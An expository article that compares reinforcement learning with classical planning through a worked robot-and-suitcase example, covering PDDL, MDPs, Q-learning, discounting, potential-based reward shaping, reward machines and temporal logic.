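# Reinforcement Learning, Classical Planning and How People Carry Task Knowledge from One Formulation to Another

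## One task written as a planning problem and as a reward problem

Reinforcement learning and classical planning are branches of artificial intelligence that both deal with choosing a series of actions when each action changes what can happen next. In reinforcement learning, a designer sets the task through rewards, which are numbers that an agent (a robot or program that acts) receives along the way, and the agent improves by trial and error. In classical planning, the designer writes the rules of the world and a goal, and a program called a planner finds a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

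The same task can be described as a goal to reach or as a reward to earn, and people seem to cope with either description. A hotel porter will put a suitcase in the back room whether he is told to do so or promised a euro once it is there. In the research proposal *From Data-based to Model-based AI*, Geffner (2019) wrote that humans "excel at using prior knowledge when dealing with new tasks", and that deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks by reward, could neither use nor produce such knowledge. As evidence about machines, he cited BabyAI, a simulated grid world in which learning agents of the time needed hundreds of thousands of demonstrations for errands that people find trivial. For humans, he cited other authors and gave no measurements. His claim may well be right, but "new tasks" covers several different things, which a small example helps to distinguish.

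### The suitcase as a planning problem

Three rooms, A, B and C, lie in a row, with a door between A and B and another between B and C. A robot with one gripper stands in B. A suitcase is in A and must end up in C.

For a planner, the designer first lists the facts that hold at the start: robot-in(B), in(suitcase, A), gripper-free, and the fixed facts about which rooms share a door. Anything missing from the list counts as false, so the designer doesn't have to add that the suitcase is not in C. The designer then defines the actions, each with preconditions that must hold before the robot can carry it out and effects that add some facts and delete others.

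| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| move(x, y) | robot-in(x), door(x, y) | robot-in(y) | robot-in(x) |
| pick-up(s, x) | robot-in(x), in(s, x), gripper-free | holding(s) | in(s, x), gripper-free |
| drop(s, x) | robot-in(x), holding(s) | in(s, x), gripper-free | holding(s) |

The goal is a single fact, in(suitcase, C). To compute the state after an action, the planner removes the action's deleted facts from the current list and inserts its added ones. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2024) write this as s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a) in *AI Planning*. Five actions reach the goal from the starting list: move to A, pick up the suitcase, move to B, move to C, drop it. No shorter plan exists, because the robot needs one move to reach the suitcase, two to carry it to C, and a pick-up and a drop.

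The standard language for such descriptions is PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), which almost all classical planners accept as input, according to *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (2025). A PDDL description has two parts. The domain holds the action rules in the table, with x, y and s as blanks. The instance supplies the objects, the starting facts and the goal. A hotel with ten rooms and three suitcases needs a longer instance but the same domain, even though the number of possible situations rises from 12 to 13,000. The robot can be in any of ten places, and for each place there are 1,000 arrangements with every suitcase on the floor and 300 with one in the gripper.

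A planner can also get guidance from the problem's rules. *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (Geffner, 2018) describes a widely used method in which the planner solves an easier version of the problem, where actions never delete facts, and uses the length of that solution to estimate the distance to the goal. In the easier version, a robot that has moved from B to A still counts as being in B, so it can enter C without walking back, and the task takes four actions instead of five. The estimate is one action too low, but the planner obtains it before the robot moves, and the procedure is the same for every classical planning problem. Large problems are still hard because, as Geffner notes, complete planning algorithms take time that grows exponentially or worse with the number of variables.

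### The suitcase as a reward problem

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually describe a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, and rewards. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In the suitcase task, the robot is in one of three rooms and the suitcase is in one of three rooms or in the gripper, which makes 3 × 4 = 12 states. There are four actions: left, right, pick up and drop. An action that is impossible in the current state, such as picking up in an empty room, uses up a step and changes nothing. Every probability here is 0 or 1, though an MDP could also include a gripper that slips one time in ten. Dropping the suitcase in room C gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. All other rewards are 0.

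A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward is multiplied by 1 on the first step, 0.9 on the second and 0.81 on the third. The five-action plan earns its only reward on the fifth step, so it is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.656. A robot that first goes into C and back delivers on the seventh step and earns 0.9⁶ = 0.531. Both routes satisfy the planning goal, so a designer who wants the short one from a planner has to give each action a cost and ask for the plan with the lowest total.

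The solution to an MDP is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. For the suitcase the best policy, with the value of each state under it, looks like this:

| | Suitcase in A | Suitcase in B | Suitcase in gripper | Suitcase in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in A | pick up, 0.729 | right, 0.729 | right, 0.81 | done |
| Robot in B | left, 0.656 | pick up, 0.81 | right, 0.9 | done |
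| Robot in C | left, 0.590 | left, 0.729 | drop, 1 | done |

Except for the final drop, each value is 0.9 times the value of the state that the action leads to. This is a simple case of the Bellman equation, V(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γV(s′)], the basis of most methods in the field. The plan passes through only five of the nine unfinished states. If a guest drags the suitcase into B while the robot is on its way to A, the plan has no action for the resulting state, whereas the policy sends the robot back to B to pick it up. *A Review of Symbolic, Subsymbolic and Hybrid Methods for Sequential Decision Making* (Núñez-Molina, Mesejo and Fernández-Olivares, 2023) treats a plan as a special case of a policy that is sufficient when each action's effect is certain and there is a single starting state.

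A learning robot starts without the table. If it picks among its four actions at random, its first delivery takes 104 steps on average. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate for every pair of state and action. After each step, it moves the estimate for the pair just tried towards the reward received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state. The first delivery changes only the estimate for dropping the suitcase in C. If the robot then happens to take the direct route every time, and each update moves the estimate all the way to its target, the estimates fill in one step further back with each delivery. The starting state gets its value of 0.656 on the fifth delivery.

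Q-learning is model-free, meaning that it acts on stored values it has learned and keeps no record of what each action leads to. A model-based method chooses its actions using a model of the world, either given or learned. In the three rooms, a model-based learner would record what each action did in each state, and once it had tried all 36 combinations of action and unfinished state, it could calculate the whole table without acting again. Reinforcement learning includes both kinds of method, so the difference between it and planning is not simply that one learns from reward by trial and the other reasons from rules. *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) defines planning as using a model and keeping only a temporary solution for some of the states, and reinforcement learning as storing a lasting solution for all of them,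 with or without a model. By these definitions, AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by playing itself with the rules built in, counts as model-based reinforcement learning.

### What each description leaves out

The PDDL version contains the rules, which learners usually aren't given in the reward version. Chen and colleagues distinguish five levels of access to the rules, from least to most. At the first, the robot is never reset as it works in the three rooms, and it sees only the results of its actions. At the second, which is the common arrangement in reinforcement learning, somebody puts everything back after each delivery. At the third, a simulator can start from any state, so the robot can practise the drop in C a hundred times without fetching the suitcase. At the fourth, the solver has the full table of probabilities and rewards. At the fifth, it has them in a structured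 form such as PDDL, which shows that moving works the same way whether the gripper is full or empty.

Giving a solver more access to a task's dynamics makes its work easier but adds to the designer's work. Moerland and colleagues note that a full description of the probabilities is typically the hardest kind of access to obtain, while any agent that can act in the real world can, by definition, learn by trial. A designer can therefore reward a robot for a delivery without knowing how the rooms connect.

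The two formulations also define the objective differently. The goal in(suitcase, C) specifies which fact must become true. After the first delivery, a reward of 1 doesn't show whether the robot earned it for delivering this suitcase or for setting down any object in C. But rewards can express comparisons that a bare goal cannot, such as a delivered suitcase being worth 1 and a hatbox 0.2. The formulations are formally closer than these differences suggest. Núñez-Molina and colleagues note that the usual reward problems in reinforcement learning can be rewritten with costs and a goal set, though whether a particular goal and a particular reward require the same behaviour depends on conditions such as how the episode ends.

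The two formulations also differ in how much carries over to a new instance. The policy table above covers only these three rooms and this suitcase, so it has no entries for the states that a fourth room would add. The PDDL domain still applies with a fourth room, so a planner can start on the new instance at once, but it has to plan afresh unless somebody has found a general policy, one that solves every instance of the domain. Reinforcement learning researchers also study families of tasks, but Chen and colleagues observe that they usually define the family by a probability distribution, which the solver may not know, while planning researchers define it explicitly in a formal language.

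### How the two fields came to work apart

The MDP comes from 1950s control theory, and the idea of learning by trial and error comes from the psychology of animal learning. The two combined into modern reinforcement learning only in the late 1980s. Planning grew out of logic and symbolic programming. Its notation of preconditions and effects goes back to STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built at the Stanford Research Institute in 1971. Geffner traces the later split to an impasse in the 1980s, when hand-written AI programs kept failing on cases their programmers had not foreseen. Researchers turned to well-defined mathematical problems, and some built learners, which derive their behaviour from data, while others built solvers, which compute an answer from a model. Núñez-Molina and colleagues see this split as one instance of the long debate over whether intelligence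 requires manipulating symbols.

Testing and teaching habits probably also kept the fields apart. Howe, Knoblock and colleagues (1998) wrote *Pddl*, the language's first manual, for a planning competition, hoping to get standard sets of problems in comparable notation. They got them for planners, but neither field could simply run its methods on the other's tests, because competition problems are text to read and typical reinforcement learning benchmarks are programs to interact with. Software called PDDLGym now converts PDDL problems into interactive environments. Moerland and colleagues found the same division in the textbooks. The standard AI text treated search and reinforcement learning in separate chapters, and the standard reinforcement learning text left out most branches of planning.

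Planning and reinforcement learning researchers have met since 2020 at the *Workshop on Bridging the Gap Between AI Planning and (Reinforcement) Learning (PRL)*, which began at ICAPS, the main planning conference, and reached its tenth edition in Dublin in June 2026. Its organisers write that the two communities "remain somewhat unaware of each other" in their problems, techniques, methodologies and evaluations. This wording is weak evidence of how wide the gap still is, because the call for PRL (2025) contains the same sentence and people who run a bridging workshop have some reason to say that there is a gap. The keynotes at PRL (2026) give a better idea of the exchange between the fields, as three planning researchers presented work with learned components. Alfonso Gerevini and Ivan Serina spoke on neural networks that learn to guide planners or write plans, and Joerg Hoffmann spoke on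 finding and repairing unsafe decisions in learned policies.

### Four ways to change the task

"The same task in a new form" can mean at least four things, and the suitcase gives a variant of each.

- A change of objective language keeps the world and the wanted behaviour and rewrites the objective. The instruction "suitcase in C" becomes "1 point for dropping the suitcase in C, discount 0.9".
- A change of access keeps the task and alters what the solver has to find out. In one version it receives the table of actions. In the other it faces four unlabelled buttons.
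- A change of wording keeps the formal structure under other names or another story. A barge fetches a container from the first of three docks on a canal and unloads it at the third. There are twelve states again, with the same moves between them.
- A change of task alters the goal or the rules, so that the right behaviour may change too. The suitcase must now end in B, and the robot should drop it after its third action.

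In each case one can look for transfer, a measurable effect of experience with one version on performance in the other. But success with one kind of change is weak evidence of success with the others. A robot that can only replay its five actions still collects 0.656, the best possible score, when the goal is replaced by points, even though it hasn't processed the new objective. When the destination changes to B, it still carries the suitcase to C. Similarly, a porter who delivers the suitcase once because he was told to and again for a euro may have worked out that both require the same delivery, or may just be repeating what he did last time.

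Agents also differ in which changes they can't handle. A classical planner treats names as arbitrary symbols, so it solves the barge version with the same five steps under new labels. It cannot begin if it has the four buttons but no table of actions. A Q-learning robot normally works from buttons alone, but it fails at first when the destination moves to B, because its stored values keep sending it to C until new trials overwrite them. After the same move, a model-based learner keeps its record of what each button does and recalculates. Readers can therefore conclude little from a finding that reinforcement learning agents transfer badly unless they know which kind of agent the experimenters used and what they changed.

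The usual comparison of planning with reinforcement learning also changes two things at once, because the planner gets a goal and the rules while the learner gets a reward and no rules. If people did better with the planning version, the cause could be the form of the objective, access to the rules, or both. To separate these effects, researchers would need two more versions of the suitcase task, one with a stated goal and unlabelled buttons, and one with points and the full table of actions.

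## Turning a goal into a reward: when the two give the same behaviour

A designer can turn a goal into a reward in several ways, some of which change which behaviour is best. In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) worked out when the conversion leaves the best behaviour unchanged, mainly for problems in which the effect of every action is certain. They start from a planning problem in which each action has a cost, the robot stops at the goal, and the best plan has the lowest total cost.

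### Changing the sign

The simplest conversion is to multiply every cost by −1 to get a reward. If each action in the suitcase task costs 1, the direct plan costs 5 and the detour through C costs 7. The corresponding rewards are −5 and −7, so the direct plan is still better. Georgiev and colleagues prove that this works for any objective that is linear in the step costs, because reversing the sign of every step cost then reverses the sign of the objective. Plain sums, discounted sums, long-run averages and their expected values all qualify.

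Turning costs into rewards by changing their sign can change which behaviour is best when the objective is to keep the largest single cost low. Suppose one route has steps costing 1 and 5, and another has two steps costing 3 each. Minimising the largest cost selects the second route. After the change of sign, the largest reward is −1 on the first route and −3 on the second, so maximising it selects the first. The proof also assumes that a step's cost depends only on the current state and action. Objectives that depend on what happened earlier need extra memory, which reward machines supply.

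The algorithms are close relatives too. Value iteration, a standard planning method, computes for each state x the lowest cost of reaching the goal from there, G(x). It sets G(x) to the minimum over actions u of ℓ(x, u) + G(x′), where ℓ is the action's cost and x′ the next state, and it repeats this for all states until the numbers stop changing. Q-learning, written with costs, moves one estimate at a time part of the way to a target:

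Q(x, u) ← (1 − ρ) Q(x, u) + ρ [ℓ(x, u) + min Q(x′, u′)]

The minimum is over the actions u′ available in the next state. The learning rate ρ is normally below 1, so that the estimate averages over random outcomes. When actions are deterministic, no averaging is needed, and Georgiev and colleagues set ρ to 1. This removes the old estimate from the formula, leaving value iteration applied to one state and action at a time, in the order the robot visits them. They prove that the estimates become exact after finitely many updates, provided the robot keeps trying every action in every state.

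### How a discount can remove the goal

Georgiev and colleagues illustrate the danger of discounting with a line of six states, numbered 0 to 5, where 5 is the goal. The robot can move left or right, and moving left at 0 leaves it at 0. An action in state x costs x + 1, so the trip from 0 to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Without a discount, the robot should go to the goal, since staying at 0 costs 1 per step forever.

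With a discount factor of 0.9, staying at 0 forever has a total discounted cost of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The trip's is 1 + 2(0.9) + 3(0.81) + 4(0.729) + 5(0.656) = 11.43, so the best policy is to stay at 0 and never reach the goal. With a discount factor of 0.95, the total is 20 for staying and 13.11 for the trip, so the robot makes the trip. The best policy changes at a discount factor of about 0.916.

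The fault is easy to miss in testing. With the same factor of 0.9, a robot that starts in state 2 still goes to the goal, because the remaining trip costs 10.65 and retreating to 0 costs 12.9. Only robots that start at 0 or 1 stay away. The fault also depends on the rising step costs. If every step cost 1, a trip of any length would have a lower total cost than staying, because the trip would incur only the first terms of the series that staying incurs in full.

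Georgiev and colleagues recommend that robots use no discount and that costs instead correspond to physical quantities such as time or energy, which they call "truecost". Their general result is weaker than that advice might suggest, because it shows only that for any goal the robot can reach but could also miss by going in circles, some combination of costs and discount makes the robot miss it. It doesn't show how often designers choose such a combination. Still, a designer can't be sure that a given discount is safe without some idea of the cost of reaching the goal.

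Many designers avoid the problem by giving a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. On the line, the trip is then worth 0.9⁴ = 0.656 and staying is worth nothing, so the robot makes the trip under any discount factor between 0 and 1. The best route is the one with the fewest steps. *Exploiting Symbolic Heuristics for the Synthesis of Domain-Specific Temporal Planning Guidance* (Brugnara, Valentini and Micheli, 2025) recovers the number of steps from the value with the formula d = log V / log γ + 1, which turns 0.656 back into five steps. But this reward ignores action costs. If there were a two-step shortcut from 0 to 5 that cost 50, the goal-only reward would make it the best route, while a planner using the original costs would still choose the original trip, which costs 15.

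The goal-only reward also needs care when outcomes are uncertain, because discounting can favour a faster policy over a more reliable one. Suppose the robot in the three rooms can throw the suitcase from A straight into C. This takes three steps and succeeds with probability 0.85, and a failed throw ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, throwing is worth 0.85 × 0.81 = 0.689 and carrying 0.656. With 0.95, throwing is worth 0.767 and carrying 0.815. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a finite set of policies and a time limit, maximising discounted reward with a factor close enough to 1 always gives the highest chance of success and, among the policies that reach it, the fewest steps. The factor required depends on the task, and in the throwing example it has to exceed 0.922.

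Ayoub and colleagues applied this to language models that reason in text before answering, with each token (a short piece of text) as a step, and shortened the reasoning on mathematics tests without losing accuracy. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that discounting also shortened the attempts of language-model agents that carry out errands across simulated apps, but made them fail more of the hard tasks. The two results are compatible, because these errands can take dozens of steps and a factor of 0.95 reduces a reward thirty steps away to about a fifth.

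### Paying for every delivery

Learners usually practise a task many times, so reaching the goal sends them back to the start. Georgiev and colleagues model this as an endless run in which the robot gets a bonus each time it reaches the goal and minimises its average cost per step. This objective can also change the best route.

Take a route that costs 10 and lasts 8 steps, and another that costs 12 and lasts 4, counting the return to the start as a step. A planner solving the task once takes the first. Under repetition with a bonus B, the first averages (10 − B)/8 per step and the second (12 − B)/4. The first remains best as long as

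(10 − B)/8 ≤ (12 − B)/4

Multiplying by 8 gives 10 − B ≤ 24 − 2B, or B ≤ 14. With a bonus of 20, the average costs are −1.25 and −2, and the expensive route is better because it collects the bonus twice as often.

A bonus can also be too small. If the robot could circle somewhere at a cost of 0.5 per step, the first route would beat circling only with a bonus above 6, so the bonus in this example must be between 6 and 14. When costs are never negative, a bonus equal to the cost of the cheapest route, here 10, always works. That route then averages exactly zero, and no other route or loop can average less. But to set this bonus, the designer must already know the cost of the best plan.

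### A comparison with equal access to the rules

Georgiev and colleagues tested a planning robot and a Q-learning robot in small grid mazes and gave neither a map. The planning robot walked around until it had tried every action in every position, then ran Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, on the map it had made. The Q-learning robot also walked around but stored only its value estimates.

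On a maze labelled Problem 10, exploration plus Dijkstra's algorithm took 0.00248 seconds of computing time on average. Greedy Q-learning, which always takes the action that looks best so far, took 0.334 seconds, about 135 times as long, and used 23 times as many actions. The difference in actions matters more for a physical robot, because its movements take far longer than its calculations.

The figure of 135 is based on the time greedy Q-learning took to use up its allowance of episodes, because it never found the right cost for every state. It had the right cost for the starting state after 0.172 seconds, which is 69 times as long as the planner took. A version that explored on 90% of its steps did get every state right, in 0.619 seconds. When the planning robot used value iteration on its map instead of Dijkstra's algorithm, it took 0.056 seconds, only six times faster than greedy Q-learning's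 full run. So keeping a map accounts for a modest part of the planner's advantage, and the rest comes from an algorithm that avoids recalculating the same states.

Small deterministic grids suit this approach well because one trial shows what an action will always do in a given position, the robot recognises positions it has visited, and the whole map fits in memory. If actions can misfire, one trial is not enough to learn what an action does. Georgiev and colleagues also ran the mazes with misfires, but they gave value iteration the exact probabilities, so it no longer had the same access to information as Q-learning. When actions worked 99.9% of the time, value iteration took 0.35 seconds on Problem 10, compared with 0.66 seconds for the fastest Q-learning setting that got every state right. At 99%, no Q-learning setting they tried on that maze got every state right, although many found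 near-optimal routes.

### Rewarding progress without changing the task

Two rewards can share a best policy and still differ greatly in how long learning takes. With the same discount, a reward of −1 per step and a reward of 1 at the goal rank all routes identically. But under the goal-only reward, a learner whose estimates start at 0 has no information to guide its choices until it first reaches the goal, which takes 104 steps on average in the three rooms. Under the step penalty, the estimate for each action it tries falls below 0, so it favours actions it hasn't tried. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) proved that this small change makes Q-learning tractable on goal-directed problems where researchers had expected exponential learning times.

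Designers often also reward progress towards the goal, which is called reward shaping. Suppose the robot gets an extra 0.2 for every pick-up, with a discount factor of 0.9. If it is standing beside the suitcase in A, picking it up and delivering it is worth 0.2 + 0.729 = 0.929. Repeatedly picking it up and putting it down forever is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.81) = 1.053, so the best policy never delivers anything. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the main paper in this area, describes a similar failure in practice. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

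*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), the paper Klassen was presenting, gives the remedy. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the suitcase task, the potential could be 0.2 while the suitcase is in the gripper and 0 otherwise. Picking it up would then earn 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and putting it down would earn −0.2. Discounted by one step, the −0.2 becomes −0.18, so the loop earns nothing. Delivery from the same position is still worth 0.729, the same as without the added reward.

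Over any episode of T steps, the added terms cancel in pairs and leave only γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state), as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out. The robot can't influence its first state. The last-state term vanishes in an endless run if the potentials are bounded, but in an episode that ends, the designer has to set the final potential to zero. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this applies even when a time limit cuts the episode off. Single steps around a loop may still earn some added reward, as the pick-up does, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the common claim that they cannot.

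Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a bad policy optimal in some task unless the designer knows more about the task's dynamics. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem in 2012 to potentials that vary over time, and in 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues published a way to turn any reward into a potential. Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that this method can change the best policy after all.

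The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the best policy, but not that learning will be fast. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that shaping produces the same updates as starting the learner's estimates at the potential, and poorly chosen starting estimates can slow learning. Müller and Kudenko gave a learner in a 25-by-25 grid the ideal potential, the true value of every state. It converged quickly when its initial estimates were 0, but had not converged after 100,000 training steps when they were either 1 or −1.

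### Planning heuristics as potentials

The true state values would make the best potential, but a designer who already had them would not need to train a learner. Classical planners already compute a rough substitute, the estimated distance to the goal. Gehring, Asai and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning*, used these estimates as potentials, so the learner receives extra reward for each step that the planner estimates will bring it closer to the goal. Computing the estimates requires the PDDL rules, so the method connects a planning goal to a reward but does not help an agent that isn't told what its actions do.

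Gehring and colleagues use the potential −(1 − γʰ)/(1 − γ), where h is the heuristic's estimate of the number of steps to the goal. They discount the heuristic because the learner discounts future steps, while planners count them in full. With −1 per step and a discount factor of 0.9, a state five steps from the goal has a value of −4.10, and one fifty steps away has a value of −9.95, so the error from using −h would grow with distance. With the discounted potential, a perfect heuristic leaves the learner nothing to correct. For the suitcase, the simplified problem without deletions gives an estimate of four steps instead of five, so the potential is −3.44 and the remaining −0.66 has to be learned.

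They trained a neural network on small problems from each of eight planning domains, repeating the training 20 times, and then used what it learned to guide a search on mostly larger problems. The table gives the number of test problems solved in four domains with the heuristic h^FF, which is computed from a simplified version of the problem in which actions delete no facts.

| Domain (test problems) | Heuristic alone | Learned without shaping | Learned with shaping |
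|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks (250) | 87 | 73 | 104 |
| Ferry (250) | 250 | 40 | 250 |
| Logistics (250) | 243 | 0 | 80 |
| Satellite (250) | 222 | 27 | 163 |

Shaping helped the learner in every domain, but learning did not always help the planner. With a second heuristic, training raised the average number of solved problems from 126 to 187 in blocks and from 138 to 234 in ferry. In logistics, where vehicles carry packages between cities, training made both heuristics worse. Gehring and colleagues also found large differences between training runs. In logistics with h^FF, the best of the 20 runs solved 189 problems, fewer than the untrained heuristic.

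Brugnara and colleagues applied the idea to temporal planning, where actions have durations and can overlap. Their planner's search never returns to an earlier state, so they could drop the discount and give a reward of -1 per step, which makes the learned value exactly the negative of the remaining plan length. In two of their three domains, this did better than a discounted reward at the goal in almost all configurations. Results in the third were mixed. This gives some practical support to Georgiev and colleagues' preference for undiscounted costs, though only for settings where states cannot repeat.

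More recent work measures progress using the goal itself. Ma and colleagues train language-model agents on errands that come with a list of automatic checks, such as whether the wake-up alarm has the right time. The list is in effect a goal made of several facts. After every turn, they rerun the checks and reward the change in the fraction passed. Unlike Ng and colleagues, they don't reset the final potential to zero, so a half-finished attempt scores above an idle one, but every success still scores above every failure. Their smallest model completed 71.5% of the standard test tasks, compared with 67.5% for the best method that rewarded only the outcome. For the largest model, the two results were nearly equal, at 78.7% and 78.5%. Adding the final fraction to the whole attempt's score brought no consistent gain, so the benefit came from crediting the turn that made the progress.

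A goal made of facts also lets a learner use its failures. In *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025), learners relabel a failed attempt as a success at whatever it did achieve. A robot that leaves the suitcase in B has failed at in(suitcase, C) but has produced a valid example of in(suitcase, B). Learners that relabelled with individual facts solved 82.4% of the test problems, while those that had to treat the entire final state as the goal solved 51.0%. A reward of 0 alone would not allow relabelling, because it doesn't specify what else could have counted as success.

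## Reward machines: one task description for planner and learner

The goals so far specify only the final state, but many instructions also restrict how to reach it. For example, a porter may have to look into room C to make sure it is free before he picks up the suitcase in A. This condition makes the robot's shortest plan two actions longer: move to C, back to B and on to A, pick up the suitcase, move to B and then C, and drop it.

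No reward on the 12 world states can express this task. In the seven-action plan, the robot is in B twice with the suitcase still in A, at the start and after visiting C. It has to go right the first time and left the second, but the world state is the same both times, and a policy gives one action per state.

A bonus for visiting C fails in the same way as the earlier bonus for pick-ups. The detour brings the robot back to the state it started from, so if the first visit raises the total reward, every later visit does too, and the robot keeps visiting C and never fetches the suitcase. If the bonus is too small to raise the total, the robot skips C and goes straight to A.

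### How the machine works

The robot needs a little memory. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) proposes a reward machine, a small finite-state machine that tracks progress through a task and gives reward accordingly. The designer lists some events that the robot can detect, gives the machine a few states, and specifies which events move it from one state to another and the reward for each transition. The suitcase task needs two working states, plus one for success and one for failure.

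| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| C not yet visited | robot is in C | C visited | 0 |
| C not yet visited | robot holds the suitcase | failure | 0 |
| C visited | suitcase lies in C | success | 1 |

After each action, a program called the labelling function detects which events hold, and the machine changes state if the table has a matching row. Otherwise, the machine stays in the same state and gives no reward. On the seven-action plan, the machine moves to "C visited" after the first action and to success after the last. On the old five-action plan, it moves to failure at the pick-up.

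The learner then treats each pair of world state and machine state as one state. There are 12 × 2 = 24 such pairs with a working machine state, but only 11 can occur before the task ends. When the robot is in B and the suitcase is in A, the learner now distinguishes two states, depending on whether the robot has visited C. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best action is right, with a value of 0.531, if it hasn't visited C, and left, with a value of 0.656, if it has. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) shows that the pairs always form an ordinary MDP, so Q-learning and other standard methods work on them without modification.

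A learner that can read the machine's table can also learn faster than one that only receives the rewards. After every action, it can work out what reward and next machine state the same action would have produced from each of the other machine states, and update its estimates for those states too. Suppose the robot enters A and picks up the suitcase too early. The attempt fails, but the learner records that the same pick-up would have brought it closer to delivery if it had already visited C. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with these extra experiences still converges to an optimal policy, as long as the robot keeps trying every action in every state.

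They also tried learning a separate skill for each transition of the machine, which can be quick but may produce a worse policy. In their example, a robot that has to bring coffee to an office learns to walk to the nearest coffee machine, even when using a more distant one would make the whole trip shorter.

A finite machine has finite memory. It can require three visits to C by using one state per visit, but it cannot require as many visits to C as to A when the number of visits is unlimited, because it would have to keep an unlimited count.

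### The same memory in PDDL and in logic

A planner can store the visit to C as an extra fact. The designer makes move(x, y) also add visited(y), and adds visited(C) to the preconditions of pick-up. visited(C) becomes true when the reward machine moves to "C visited". With these changes, the planner finds the seven-action plan.

The PDDL rules make an early pick-up impossible, while the reward machine allows it and ends the attempt. With PDDL, the designer also has to change the rules of the world to express a wish about the robot's behaviour, then change them back for the next guest, who doesn't care whether anybody looks into C. A reward machine doesn't require changes to those rules, and a planner that knows them can use the machine unchanged by searching over the same pairs of states that the learner uses.

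Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a more compact notation for such tasks. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic: F means "at some point", G "always", X "at the next step", and p U q "p holds until q does". With short names for the three events in the table, the suitcase task is

(¬holding U in-C) ∧ F delivered

In words, the robot doesn't hold the suitcase until it has been in C, and at some point the suitcase is delivered. A small change to the formula can change which plans satisfy it. *LTL-Transfer* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2022) calls the ordering above "hard" and distinguishes it from a "soft" one, which here would be F(in-C ∧ F holding), meaning that at some point the robot is in C, and then or later it holds the suitcase. The old five-action plan satisfies the soft version because the robot is holding the suitcase when it enters C.

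According to Liu and colleagues, Camacho and colleagues proved in 2019 that any formula that a finite run can show to be satisfied has an equivalent reward machine. A designer can therefore write a task as a one-line formula, and a program can turn it into a table that works for both planning and learning. The planner and learner then share a language for objectives, but the learner, unlike the planner, still has to find out by trial what its actions do.

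### Plans as instructions for a learner

A designer often knows the rules of a task roughly but not in detail. *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning* (Illanes, Yan and colleagues, 2020) uses a planner for the rough rules and a learner for the details. In its main example, a robot on a grid fetches coffee and mail for an office. The designer writes preconditions and effects only for large actions such as get-coffee and deliver-mail, and the planner combines these actions into a plan. For each large action, the robot learns a policy that chooses single steps to achieve the action's effects.

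A plan with a fixed order wastes steps if it puts the coffee first when the mail is closer. Illanes and colleagues therefore also relaxed the plan to keep only the necessary orderings, such as getting the coffee before delivering it, and let the robot learn which errand to do first.

They prove that a robot following such a plan optimally is certain to reach the goal if the planning model is consistent with the world. The model is consistent if each learned policy, once optimal, always finishes and changes exactly the facts listed in the rule for its large action. The plan may still rule out the best route. The relaxed plan can give a better policy than the fixed order, and letting the robot choose freely among its skills can give a better one still.

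The robot practised four office tasks in turn and kept its skills from one to the next. On the last task, the relaxed plan led to a policy about 10 steps from the optimum after 70,000 training steps. A learner with the same set of skills but no plan needed at least 1.8 million steps to do as well, though it ended slightly better, about 5 steps from the optimum. Plain Q-learning reached the optimum after 3.85 million steps. The comparison with Q-learning overstates the plan's benefit, because Q-learning started each task from nothing while the skills had already been trained on three tasks. The learner without a plan also had those trained skills, so its result is better evidence that the plan itself saved training.

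Illanes and colleagues also tested a grid world modelled on Minecraft, where their planning model was not consistent. A robot that carries wood across a tool bench turns it into a plank, even if the task requires wood. The fixed plan still gave reasonable results after little training, but the relaxed plan did no better than having no plan. Results with the relaxed plan improved considerably when the robot kept checking which part of the plan was still valid, but the robot never reached a high-quality policy this way.

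### Reusing skills under a new formula

A robot that has learned to satisfy some formulas may be able to satisfy others without more training. In terms of the suitcase variants, this is a change of task in the same world. Liu and colleagues trained a simulated robot on 50 formulas in a 19-by-19 grid containing nine kinds of object, then gave it 500 new formulas about the same objects, and it satisfied over 90% of them.

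The method cuts the learned policies into pieces and labels each piece with the condition that holds while it runs and the condition that ends it. It then turns the new formula into a reward machine and looks for a path to success on which every transition has a matching piece. If no such path exists, the robot doesn't start.

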